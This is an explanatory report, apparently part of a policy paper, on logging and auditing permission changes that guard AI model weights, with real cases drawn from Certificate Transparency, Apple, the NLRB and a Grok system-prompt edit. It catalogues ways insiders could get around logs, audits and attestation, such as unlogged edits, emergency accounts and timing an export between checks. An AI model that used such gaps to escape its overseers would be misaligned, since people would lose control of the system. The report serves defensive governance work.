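A witness would sign the checkpoint that covers entry 6, because the log has grown properly and the witness never sees the entry. A monitor has to read "approvals 2 changed to 1" and ask why. To do that, it must know what the entries ought to contain. A witness doesn't need that knowledge, so one witness can serve thousands of unrelated logs.

Some witnesses also keep a full copy of the log, which makes them mirrors. Benjamin and colleagues note that a witness checking only consistency needs few resources to run but does not guarantee that the entries survive.

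### How Certificate Transparency works

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that ties a web address to an encryption key, which browsers use to tell the real google.com from an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and usually any of them can issue one for any site. The industry developed Certificate Transparency in response to a 2011 attack in which hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

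The authority submits each certificate to several public logs, run by different organisations. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a set time. The authority or the website passes these timestamps on to the browser. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency* policy, Chrome rejects a publicly trusted certificate that lacks timestamps from enough distinct logs. Monitors download the logs and tell website owners about new certificates for their domains.

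Google also checks the logs themselves. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists Google's requirements for them, including 99 per cent availability and entirely consistent contents. Engineers on a rota aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

An authority can still issue a false certificate, but either Chrome will reject it or the victim can find it by checking the logs.

### Symantec

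On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, a security company, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version of a certificate that goes into the logs, and the rules treat issuing one like issuing the certificate itself. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in two logs. It was valid for one day and came from an internal test at Symantec. Google could find it because Chrome had required logging since that January for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type.

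Symantec reported 23 unauthorised test certificates after what it called an "exhaustive review" (Wilson, 2015, *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*). Google found more in the logs with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). On October 12 Symantec announced another 164, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Its first count had missed 99 per cent of the total known by then. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates the practice back to April 2009 in its record *CA/Symantec Issues*. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016.

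On January 19, 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher with no stake in any of the domains, published about 270 suspicious certificates that he had found by searching the logs for words such as "test" and "example". Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates in its name. Thirty-one were still valid, and Symantec revoked them the next day.

CrossCert's managers had done something close to an executive override. Symantec's software flagged the certificates as violations, but the managers authorised their staff to override the flags, according to *Issue T*, Symantec's account of the affair. The software recorded each override correctly, but Mozilla found that Symantec had no procedure for reviewing those records. CrossCert had also passed an outside audit for the year to June 2016. All 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June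 2016, so the auditors could not have come across them. An outsider found the problem by reading a public log.

Browser makers agreed in July 2017 to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) said that Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016 starting around April 17, 2018, and all the rest starting around October 23, 2018. Mozilla planned the same for Firefox in May and October. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the plan. Symantec, meanwhile, announced that it would sell its certificate business to a competitor.

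Detecting the first certificate took at most four days, but the full penalty took more than three years. Some of that delay was deliberate, to give website owners time to replace their certificates.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but nobody raised them publicly until September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

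Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them, but the other seven remained valid for between 9 and 103 days. Fina said the certificates came from internal tests in which somebody had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but could not rule it out.

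Cloudflare was an unlikely victim, since it runs its own certificate logs and a monitor that alerts its customers. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses like 1.1.1.1. Even with those alerts, Cloudflare owns too many names for its staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had also left them off for some of its domains.

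The delays continued after the public post. Cloudflare received one report on September 2 and another early on September 3, and its staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list at 10:59 that morning reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, told Cloudflare at 21:27 that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

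Cloudflare called the detection lucky for another reason. Most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina's certificates would have worked even if Fina had not logged them. Google plans to remove the option of leaving certificates unlogged for websites. In the design by Benjamin and colleagues, the authority issues a certificate by adding it to its own log, and the browser accepts the certificate only with proof that it is in the log and signatures from enough outside parties. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates of this kind for early 2027. Google also suggests that continuous outside monitoring could take over the function of annual audits.

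### Secret entries with no outside owner

An AI lab could adopt the log, checkpoints and witnesses almost unchanged, but it would have a harder time finding equivalent readers. Google searched the log for google.com because it owns the domain and knew which certificates it had ordered. No one outside the hypothetical lab owns the rule on weight exports or knows how many approvers it should require.

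A lab also could not safely publish its permission changes, because a thief could learn from them which employees can reach the weights, how many people he would have to deceive, and when an emergency account is open. But if the lab keeps the log secret, independent researchers can't search it on their own initiative the way Ayer did.

Enforcement also differs. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, and Google, which makes Chrome, does not answer to the authorities that issue them. A lab controls the software that applies its own access rules, so its chief executive could have that software changed to accept a rule that no witness has seen.

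A certificate for google.com that Google never ordered is also wrong on its face, whereas a loosened rule may have an innocent reason.

### Publishing a sealed entry

A lab could publish a commitment to each log entry, which is a hash that fixes the text without revealing it. Outsiders could then keep copies of the commitments while the entries stay secret.

Hashing the entry alone would not hide it well. If the invented lab has 1,000 employees, 200 access rules and 50 standard kinds of change, there are ten million possible combinations. Someone who knows the format and the time of an entry could hash them all in seconds and see which one matches. The neighbouring hash in an ordinary inclusion proof has the same weakness. The lab therefore adds a salt, a fresh string of 32 random bytes, before hashing. With salt $r_6$ and text $d_6$, the commitment and the leaf of the tree are

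$$C_6 = H(r_6 \,\|\, d_6), \qquad h_6 = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, C_6).$$

The lab publishes $C_6$ and keeps $r_6$ and $d_6$ private. An outsider trying to guess the entry would also have to guess 32 random bytes, which is infeasible. To open the commitment for a cleared reader, meaning someone the lab has agreed may see its secrets, the lab gives her $r_6$ and $d_6$. She hashes them and checks the result against the public value. The lab would have to find a hash collision to show her a milder text than the one it committed to, or to show two readers different texts.

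Some existing systems also show outsiders hashes instead of the full data. Benjamin and colleagues' logs contain hashes of websites' public keys, mainly to save space, and a website's owner can still spot a hash they don't recognise. Unmitigated Risk's *Global Consistency for AKD* describes witnesses who sign for a directory of encryption keys but see only a log of its root hashes. In neither case does the log's keeper have as strong a motive to withhold an entry as the invented chief executive does.

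He could refuse to open entry 6, or have somebody delete its salt and claim it was an accident. The reader would still know that a sixth entry exists and roughly when it was made, and she could report that the lab would not show it to her. A better arrangement is for a mirror to receive an encrypted copy of each salt and text before it countersigns, while the cleared readers hold the decryption key. The lab could not then take the entries back. Because the mirror could not read the copies, it could not tell whether they were genuine, so a reader would have to decrypt new entries promptly and compare them with the commitments.

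### Who could sign and who could read

Witnesses for a sealed log need no clearance, so a lab can choose from many candidates, including universities, civil-society groups, foreign government agencies and rival labs. A rival has a good reason not to help the lab conceal anything.

Witnessing a log takes very little work. *Certificate Transparency*, by the independent network operator IPng, reports that IPng's trial witness handled 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs in a load test. But in 2026 IPng had not yet launched its production witness, and Google's team was preparing its own, according to Transparency.dev. A lab that wanted guaranteed hourly signatures would have to contract for them.

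Monitors are scarcer because they need clearance, enough technical knowledge to understand an access rule, and a salary that the chief executive cannot stop. Staff of a government AI security institute, embedded evaluators, or specialists employed by the board could do the job.

Employees could do some of the monitoring. In systems that publish users' encryption keys, each user's own device usually monitors that user's record, according to IETF's *updates in witness ecosystem* (2024). The equivalent at the invented lab would be an automatic message to everyone whose approval a rule required before it was changed. The engineer on the second team, who is the closest thing the rule has to an owner, would learn that exports no longer need her consent. But she works for the chief executive, so an outside reader should receive the same message.

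Either kind of reader could be overwhelmed by the number of entries, as Cloudflare was. At 10,000 entries a day, nearly all of them temporary grants and expiries, nobody would read everything. The lab could record changes to the rules themselves in a separate log, which might get four entries a week. A monitor could read all of those and a random sample of the rest. She would also have to act quickly, because Google took up to four days to deal with its own certificate, and that would be too slow to interrupt the 44-hour export at the invented lab.

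### What counts and timing give away

Even a sealed log shows how many entries it has and when they arrived. If the invented lab's log of rule changes grows by four entries in most weeks and by 30 in one week of October, every witness knows that something happened, perhaps a reorganisation, a security incident or the approach of a launch. A journalist could ask about it, and a competitor or a spy could draw the same inference. An intruder who saw a burst of emergency access at night would know that the lab's engineers were busy.

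The number of log entries is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The chief executive can remove the second approver with a single entry, which attracts no attention in an ordinary week. Outsiders who see only hashes will notice mass changes but miss a single change like this.

A lab can obscure the timing and number of real entries by issuing checkpoints at fixed hours and adding dummy entries, so that the log always grows by, say, 50 a week. The cleared monitor opens the dummies too and discards them. Each month she could publish a short statement that she had opened all 200 new entries, that a certain number loosened a rule, and that the lab had explained each of those. If the lab considers even how many entries loosened a rule too sensitive to publish, she could report only how many entries the lab failed to open or explain.

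## Making sure every permission change is recorded

The monitor's monthly statement covers only changes that were logged. Suppose an engineer at the invented lab opens the export software's settings and changes the 2 to a 1 by hand, without creating entry 6. The checkpoints still agree, the witnesses still sign them, and the monitor truthfully reports that she read every entry and found no loosening.

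This is the completeness problem: an event that never became a record leaves nothing to hash.

### Comparing the log with the live system

An auditor can look for unlogged changes by replaying the log. She starts with a full list of the rules and of everyone's rights on the day the log began, $S_0$, and applies each logged change $\Delta_i$ in order. The result is the state that the lab's access systems should be in after $n$ entries:

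$$S_n = \Delta_n(\dots\Delta_2(\Delta_1(S_0))).$$

She then compares $S_n$ with the live systems' settings. If the log implies that a change needs two approvers but the software requires only one, somebody changed the rule without logging it.

This catches changes that last. But the chief executive needs the looser rule only for the minute in which one person approves the export. The engineer can then restore the two-approval rule while the 44-hour transfer continues. An auditor who takes one snapshot a day at a random time has a 1-in-1,440 chance of hitting that minute. She would do better to compare every export with the rule listed in the log for that time. She would then notice an export with only one approval, as long as the export itself left a record.

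### Making a change depend on its entry

A stronger remedy is to build the access systems so that a change takes effect only after it is logged. An engineer who skips the log then cannot loosen any permissions.

At the invented lab, this could work as follows. The lab stores its weights only in encrypted form. A key service, which is a small program on a dedicated machine, holds the decryption key and releases it to an export job only when the job satisfies the policy. A change to the policy takes four steps:

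1. The lab keeps the policy as code, meaning a text file that the software reads and applies directly. An engineer edits the three lines of the export rule in that file, because the key service has no settings page.
2. The people whose approval the current policy requires for such a change sign a hash of the new file. Nobody can swap in a different text after they have signed.
3. The lab adds a sealed entry for the new file to the log and issues a checkpoint, which the witnesses countersign.
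4. The key service receives the file, its salt, an inclusion proof and the countersigned checkpoint. If they pass its checks, it applies the new policy. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Languages for writing such policies already exist, including Cedar. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives an example Cedar policy that lets new software into production only if its tests passed, at least two people approved it and a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.

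The key service has to check three things:

```
the file and salt match an entry in the log
at least 4 of 5 witnesses signed the checkpoint
the entry is newer than the policy now in force
```

The last line is there because an inclusion proof shows only that a text was logged at some point. Without that line, if the lab had used a one-approver rule for a week two years ago, an engineer could present the old file with its genuine proof. The lab could also log a stricter rule for show and never deliver it to the key service. To prevent this, the service has to follow the log of rule changes itself and stop releasing keys if it finds a newer policy it has not received.

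If the engineer now gives the service an unlogged file that lowers the number of people required for an export to 1, the service rejects it because it matches no log entry, and exports still need two people. If the chief executive gets the change approved and logged, the service accepts it and one person can export the weights. He can still change the rule, but the change takes effect only after the witnesses have signed for a log entry that the monitor can ask to see.

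When too few witnesses respond, the old policy stays in force, so exports continue and only policy changes are delayed. The delay is acceptable when a change loosens the policy, but less so when the lab dismisses an employee and wants to revoke her access within minutes. The service could therefore apply removals of access immediately and log them afterwards. The lab would have to define these removals narrowly, because removing the monitor's access to the log would otherwise qualify, and that reduces monitoring.

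### Apple's private servers

Apple has run a system on this principle since 2024, although its log covers server software rather than access policies. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. A server has to decrypt a request to answer it, and a user normally cannot tell whether the company has added code that keeps a copy.

Apple publishes a measurement (effectively a hash) of all the code that runs on these servers in an append-only log. Before a phone sends a request, it obtains a hardware-signed statement of what software each server is running. It then encrypts the request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. If an engineer installed unlogged software on a server, that server couldn't read new requests from phones.

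Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are out. Outsiders may know for up to three months that a new version exists without being able to examine it, much like witnesses who hold a sealed entry.

Apple also did away with emergency access. It argues that even well-designed emergency routes are exceptionally hard to limit while an engineer is using them. For example, someone backing up a server during an outage might copy user data by accident. Apple's servers have no remote shell, the usual tool for running commands on a distant machine, and cannot load extra code while running. This suits servers that answer a request and then delete it. Engineers rescuing a failing training run would probably find it much harder to work without such tools.

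Customers' devices check the log outside Apple's data centres. Apple also writes the software for those devices, but anyone can buy one and examine how it works. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol, with some deviations in how they handle the tokens that authorise requests.

The invented lab's key service is inside the lab, so the chief executive can have it replaced. To get a check outside his control, the lab could split the decryption key and give half to another organisation, which would release its half only after checking the log itself. This organisation would need to see the policy and each export request, but not the weights.

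The technique does not depend on Apple's chips. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that also runs on Intel and Nvidia hardware.

### What remote attestation proves

The hardware-signed statement that a phone checks is a remote attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how it works. When a protected program starts, the processor hashes its initial code and configuration to get a measurement. Whoever wants to check the machine sends it a nonce, a number used only once, and the processor signs the measurement and the nonce together. The checker then confirms that:

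- the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer;
- the measurement matches one on a list she trusts;
- the nonce is the one she sent, so the reply is not an old one.

An auditor could ask the hypothetical lab's key service for an attestation every hour. If somebody had replaced the service with a version that ignores the log, the measurement in the attestation would differ from the approved one.

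To rely on that result, she would have to trust several parties. The manufacturer certifies the processor's keys and could certify a false one. The hardware also has to resist people with physical access to it, including the lab, which owns the building. Apple addresses the risk from physical access by taking high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, and an observer from outside the company monitors the later checks in the data centre. In Google's data centres, Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestations rooted in the hardware of at least two independent vendors.

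Attestation can show that the key service runs the approved program, such as version 14, but somebody also has to read that program to establish that it refuses unlogged policies.

The measurement describes the program at launch, so it can miss a loosened rule. If the key service reads the required number of approvers from a database after it starts, changing that number from 2 to 1 doesn't change the measurement. The lab therefore has to include the policy in the measurement or, as in the design above, measure a program that accepts only logged policies. A checker can also verify configuration text. Bicakci reports that Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

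An attestation from one machine also cannot rule out a second machine with a copy of the decryption key. Apple generates its servers' keys in hardware from which they cannot be copied. A lab that did the same would still want a backup, because losing one machine could otherwise make the weights unreadable. The backup would need the same protection as the original.

### Lost and late entries

Entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. If software announces a decision before it has saved the record, a crash in between erases the record while the decision stands. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what it costs to wait. The test used an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers:

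| What the software does before it replies | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decides, without recording anything | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signs a record and leaves it in the computer's memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signs a record and waits until it is in storage | 16 ms | about 242 |

Waiting makes each decision more than a hundred times slower. That would be a serious problem for a busy AI service, but not for the invented lab's log, which receives about one entry every nine seconds.

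Beshane's prototype also numbers its records consecutively. If it fails to save one, it stops working until someone restarts it, and on restart it rejects a log with a missing number. Each caller gets a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached storage. At the invented lab, an engineer who kept her receipt could later demand the matching entry. The chief executive could still order staff to bypass the guarded software, or an administrator to replace the code, keys and logs together, and Beshane acknowledges that the prototype does not cover either case.

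Dividing duties among separate parties doesn't guarantee a complete record of what each party did, because a busy system can lose entries without crashing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which separate components propose, approve, execute and audit an AI agent's actions, and record them in a shared ledger. When two programs wrote to the ledger at once, 9.66 per cent of the records disappeared without warning. With eight programs, 31.32 per cent did.

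Beshane's prototype prevents such collisions by letting only one worker write at a time. The others queue, and with eight workers the median delay rises to 32 milliseconds. A lab can add another safeguard by making each change depend on its log entry. If the entry is lost, the change doesn't work, and the engineer who asked for it will complain.

Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal deals with false entries more than lost ones. Before taking a risky action, an AI agent has to collect signed statements from independent sources, each confirming one fact. Each statement includes the request's identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse old statements. A separate hub checks the signatures, applies the policy and logs the decision.

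The invented lab could apply this to the chief executive's data-centre move. Each of the forty exports would need a signed statement from the facilities team that the move is scheduled, and another from the network team that the destination belongs to the lab. The chief executive would then have to persuade two more teams to sign false statements. Salfeld-Nebgen describes a proof of concept but gives no performance figures, and concedes that a valid signature does not make a statement true.

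The technology needed for all this is available. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose similar records for software that designs biological materials. They consider the technical components mature and are more concerned about who would run the shared infrastructure and whether institutions have the staff to review the records.

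### Ways around the log

Even a well-built log misses some cases where access is loosened, because the person who benefits may not need a permission change or may act outside the control of the software that enforces permissions. An auditor can still look for traces of these cases in other records.

| Gap | Example at the invented lab | Trace an auditor could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rights granted earlier | An administrator could already export weights when the log began | The initial list of rights, and records of each use |
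| Emergency access | Somebody exports weights through the emergency account | The opening of the account, with no matching outage or later review |
| Spoken instructions | The chief executive tells both approvers to say yes | Approvals within seconds, identical reasons, and the approvers' own memories |
| Roles whose meaning shifts | A reorganisation splits one team in two, so close colleagues count as "different teams" | Personnel records that differ from what the rule's authors assumed |
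| Copies outside the system | A research cluster holds an unencrypted copy of the weights | Storage bills, network traffic and searches for very large files |
| Control over the enforcing software | Engineers install a key service that ignores the log | A changed measurement, an unexplained restart or a missed hourly attestation |

Most of these traces come from records kept for other purposes, such as the cloud provider's storage bills and the personnel department's records of who works for whom. The chief executive may control most of these departments, but to erase the traces he would have to think of every record and involve more people in changing them, and he does not control the provider's copy of the bill.

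The traces are weaker evidence than a log entry. Two approvals within five seconds may mean both approvers were in the same meeting, and a storage bill can rise because of an ordinary experiment. An auditor would use the traces to decide what to ask about.

A reorganisation is especially awkward because it can change who may approve access without anyone editing the access rules. The lab could define "different teams" in the policy by listing the teams and their heads, so that a reorganisation doesn't affect approvals until somebody changes the list and logs the change.

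### The National Labor Relations Board

A dispute at a US government agency shows how hard it is to establish what happened when the record is in doubt. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles disputes between employers, workers and unions. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on its computer systems, made a sworn declaration about staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration initiative to cut costs. His lawyers sent it to Congress as part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

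Berulis said that on March 3 an assistant chief information officer relayed by telephone an instruction that staff keep no logs or records of the accounts they created for DOGE. The accounts were to have "tenant owner" rights, which exceeded those of the agency's own chief information officer and would have let their holders hide or remove logs. Berulis had to give a reason and get approval each time he used his own highest role, and that access expired after an hour at most. His evidence for the instruction is second-hand, from an official who said he had received it.

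The indirect traces he described resemble those in the table. After users complained that they could not log in, he found that access policies in place for over a year had changed with no approval on file. A monitoring tool was off. Cloud costs rose by 8 per cent in a month with no new resources to explain the increase, and about ten gigabytes of data left the case management system. He could not establish what the data was or who had taken it, partly for the innocent reason that the agency had never had good tools for detecting insiders.

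NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reported that internal documents corroborated the whistleblower's account and that 11 technical experts had reviewed it. An NLRB spokesman denied the account, telling NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems and that an internal investigation had found no breach. A White House spokesperson said DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent" in its work across the government, including at the NLRB.

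A year later, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026). NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, 2025, six weeks after the alleged telephone call. The agency then took on two DOGE staff until July 25. GAO found no sign-ins to their accounts in that period. It did not examine March, which it left to the NLRB's inspector general.

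GAO's finding therefore neither confirms nor refutes the allegation. Its method would also have been poorly suited to examining the events of March, because an auditor can check an account's sign-ins only if she knows the account exists, and Berulis alleged that the agency had deliberately left accounts unrecorded.

GAO could not verify what access rights even the two known employees had held, because the NLRB had deleted their accounts on individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. For three systems, the staff had requested access only orally, and the agency had no document showing what level they wanted. A log entry for each grant would have survived the deletion of the account, and if no account could work without an entry, someone would have had to write down the oral request.

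beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which reposts part of a Wired article, says the deletions eliminated the records of what DOGE staff accessed and when. GAO makes the narrower claim that it could no longer verify the level of access, though it still had the sign-in logs of the staff's main network accounts. The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026.

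### Whether the published text is what runs

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said in a post on X that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and circumvented its review process. The post did not name the person responsible.

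xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone can see each edit to the published text.

Publishing the prompt on GitHub lets outsiders object to what xAI is willing to show them, but the published file does not control the live bot. An employee who got around the review again could change the running prompt without changing the public file. Users noticed the change in May because it affected Grok's answers, but the public would see no such sign of a loosened export rule.

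To tie the two together, xAI would have to include a hash of the prompt in what its servers attest, and users' software would have to refuse servers whose prompt was not in the public log. Apple comes close to this for code, but attestation identifies the binary file that a machine runs, not the human-readable source code it was compiled from. To connect the binary with its source, outsiders need a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary.

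Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple's builds are not reproducible and that Apple publishes only part of the source. When they sent altered tokens to the live servers, they found that a signature check in the published source seemed to be inactive. Another check kept out anyone without a valid token, so the immediate damage was small. But someone who had only read the source would have believed the servers were checking those signatures.

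They found the discrepancy by testing what the servers did, and an auditor could test the invented lab's export rule this way too. At unannounced times, and with only one approval, she would request the export of a dummy file encrypted and sized like real weights. If the key service released the key, the rule in force would differ from the one in the log. The engineers must not be able to tell her request from a real one, or they could restore the second-approval requirement just for her test.

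## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits check about access changes

Frontier labs already pay outside auditors to examine some of their access controls, usually under SOC 2 or ISO 27001. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company that meets it receives a certificate. Under both, auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. The chief executive of the invented lab could therefore have the export rule rewritten through the proper procedure, and the lab could still pass its audit.

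### How a SOC 2 examination works

A bank that stores data with a cloud provider cannot send its own inspectors to every provider it uses. SOC 2 lets the provider hire one accountant and show the report to all its customers.

Most companies share these reports privately, but METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is public. It covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's management described the platform, listed its security promises, identified the risks, chose which of the AICPA's criteria applied, and documented the controls meant to satisfy them. Management then signed an assertion that the description was accurate and the controls suitably designed. An accounting firm, Insight Assurance, gathered evidence on both points and gave a favourable opinion.

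This was a Type 1 report, which covers the design of the controls on a single day, here August 1, 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, such as the year ending September 30, 2025, in OneTrust's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025).

In a Type 2 examination, the accountant tests the controls and lists the results. If a control requires a manager's approval and the accountant finds a case without one, she records an exception. Here, an exception is a failed test, whereas a policy exception is permission to depart from a rule. Management can respond to the exceptions, as OneMeta did in a separate part of its report. The opinion can stay favourable unless the failures are serious enough to matter to the report's users.

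At the invented lab, a Type 1 report could show what the export rule was on one day. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would pick some of the year's exports and check whether each had the approvals the rule required.

### The criteria on access, monitoring and change

The AICPA numbers its criteria. Those most relevant to permission changes are in groups CC6 (access), CC7 (monitoring) and CC8 (change management). METR's report gives their wording and the controls METR uses to meet them:

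| Criterion | What the company must do | One of METR's controls |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.2 | Authorise users before giving them credentials, and remove the credentials when the authorisation ends | A checklist for departing staff |
| CC6.3 | Grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, considering least privilege and segregation of duties | A review of everyone's access each quarter |
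| CC7.1 | Detect configuration changes that create new vulnerabilities | A log management tool |
| CC7.2 | Monitor systems for signs of malicious acts, disasters and errors | Alerts when activity passes set thresholds |
| CC8.1 | Authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems, data and procedures | Review and approval before a change goes live |

Least privilege means giving people only the rights their work requires. Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone, as the invented lab's export rule is meant to do.

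None of these criteria specifies how many people must approve a change. The criteria are "outcome-based", as a commenter told the California Privacy Protection Agency, so each company chooses how to meet them. The AICPA also provides optional guidance called points of focus, which it revised in 2022 without changing the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). The revised guidance encourages companies to consider every kind of account, including those that software uses.

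BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* also lists an addition to CC6.3 about reviewing access roles and rules. An accountant following up on it might ask the invented lab why one approver is now enough. Cyberday's *CC8.1* lists hints for that criterion, including creating a baseline configuration, a record of how systems should be set up. But the company being audited writes that baseline and can update it whenever it changes a setting.

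### How ISO 27001 certification works

SOC 2 produces a report rather than a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* notes. For an ISO 27001 certificate, the company first defines the scope of its security programme, meaning the teams, sites, products and systems it covers. It then assesses its risks and writes a statement of applicability. The statement records which of the 93 controls in the standard's Annex A the company uses, which it leaves out, and why.

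An auditor from a certification body reviews these documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The auditor records failures as nonconformities, and the company must correct the serious ones before it gets the certificate.

Several Annex A controls bear on the export rule:

- 5.3 requires the company to separate conflicting duties.
- 5.18 requires it to grant, review, change and remove access rights according to its own access policy.
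- 8.2 restricts administrators' powerful rights.
- 8.15 requires it to keep, protect and analyse logs.
- 8.32 requires a procedure for changes to systems.

One procedure can serve both standards. Blue Whale Apps' *Change Management Policy* cites both ISO 27001's control 8.32 and SOC 2's CC8.1. It sorts changes into routine changes approved in advance, normal changes that need an evaluation, and emergency changes.

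An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years. The auditor does a surveillance audit covering only part of the security programme at least once a year, and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Between audits, the company must tell the certification body about major changes to the programme, but requiring fewer approvers for one action would probably not count as major. The certificate shows the scope and dates, but not nonconformities or rule changes.

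### What the labs' audits cover

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, shows which audits cover each of eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer platform and the coding assistant Codex. A second list covers two government versions. OpenAI announced its current ISO 27001 certificate on its *Trust Portal* and named the developer platform, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Its contract terms, *Security Measures*, describe access limits mainly in terms of customer data.

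On a help page about its commercial products, Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, about a Texas state certification, says that Claude's business services run in a production environment that SOC 2 auditors have assessed.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public list of what its audits cover includes training systems, unreleased models or weight storage. The audits may still cover some of them. A server that runs a model for customers needs a copy of the weights, so an accountant who examines the production systems may also check who can access that copy. Staff may also use the same sign-in system for research and products, so checks on that system could cover both. The full reports might show what was checked, but OpenAI gives its report only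 to people with accounts on its portal, and Anthropic provides copies on request.

The scope is commercial because customers commission or demand these reports to find out whether their own data is safe. But under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), an accountant can apply the same criteria to an entire organisation or a single division. METR included its production platform and left out developers' sandboxes and other non-production accounts. A frontier lab that drew the same boundary could leave out the research cluster that holds its newest model.

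### Twenty-five changes out of 2,000

Suppose the invented lab does include weight storage in the audit's scope. It makes 2,000 permission changes during the year, not counting temporary access, and the accountant tests 25 chosen at random. If exactly one of the 2,000 was improper, her chance of picking it is 25/2,000, or 1.25 per cent.

More generally, if $k$ of $N$ changes were improper and she samples $n$, the chance that she finds at least one is

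$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the number of possible samples with no improper change divided by the total number of possible samples. With ten improper changes, $P$ is about 12 per cent.

| Changes tested | Chance of finding a single improper change | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25% | 12% |
| 60 | 3% | 26% |
| 500 | 25% | 94% |
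| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |

Auditors can also find no problems in a sample even when many changes were improper. If 220 of the 2,000 changes were improper, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Sampling works reasonably well for checking whether staff usually follow a routine procedure, because habitual failures tend to turn up in the sample. It is more likely to miss a single improper change, which is all the chief executive needs. The accountant can improve her odds by choosing the riskier changes. If 200 of the 2,000 changes altered a rule and the rest altered one person's rights, drawing all 25 samples from those 200 would raise her chance of finding a single improper rule change to 12.5 per cent.

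With a complete log, the auditor would not have to sample. A program could check all 2,000 entries in seconds for missing approvals, people who approved their own requests, and access rights that stayed active past their end date. She could then read the 200 rule changes herself, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

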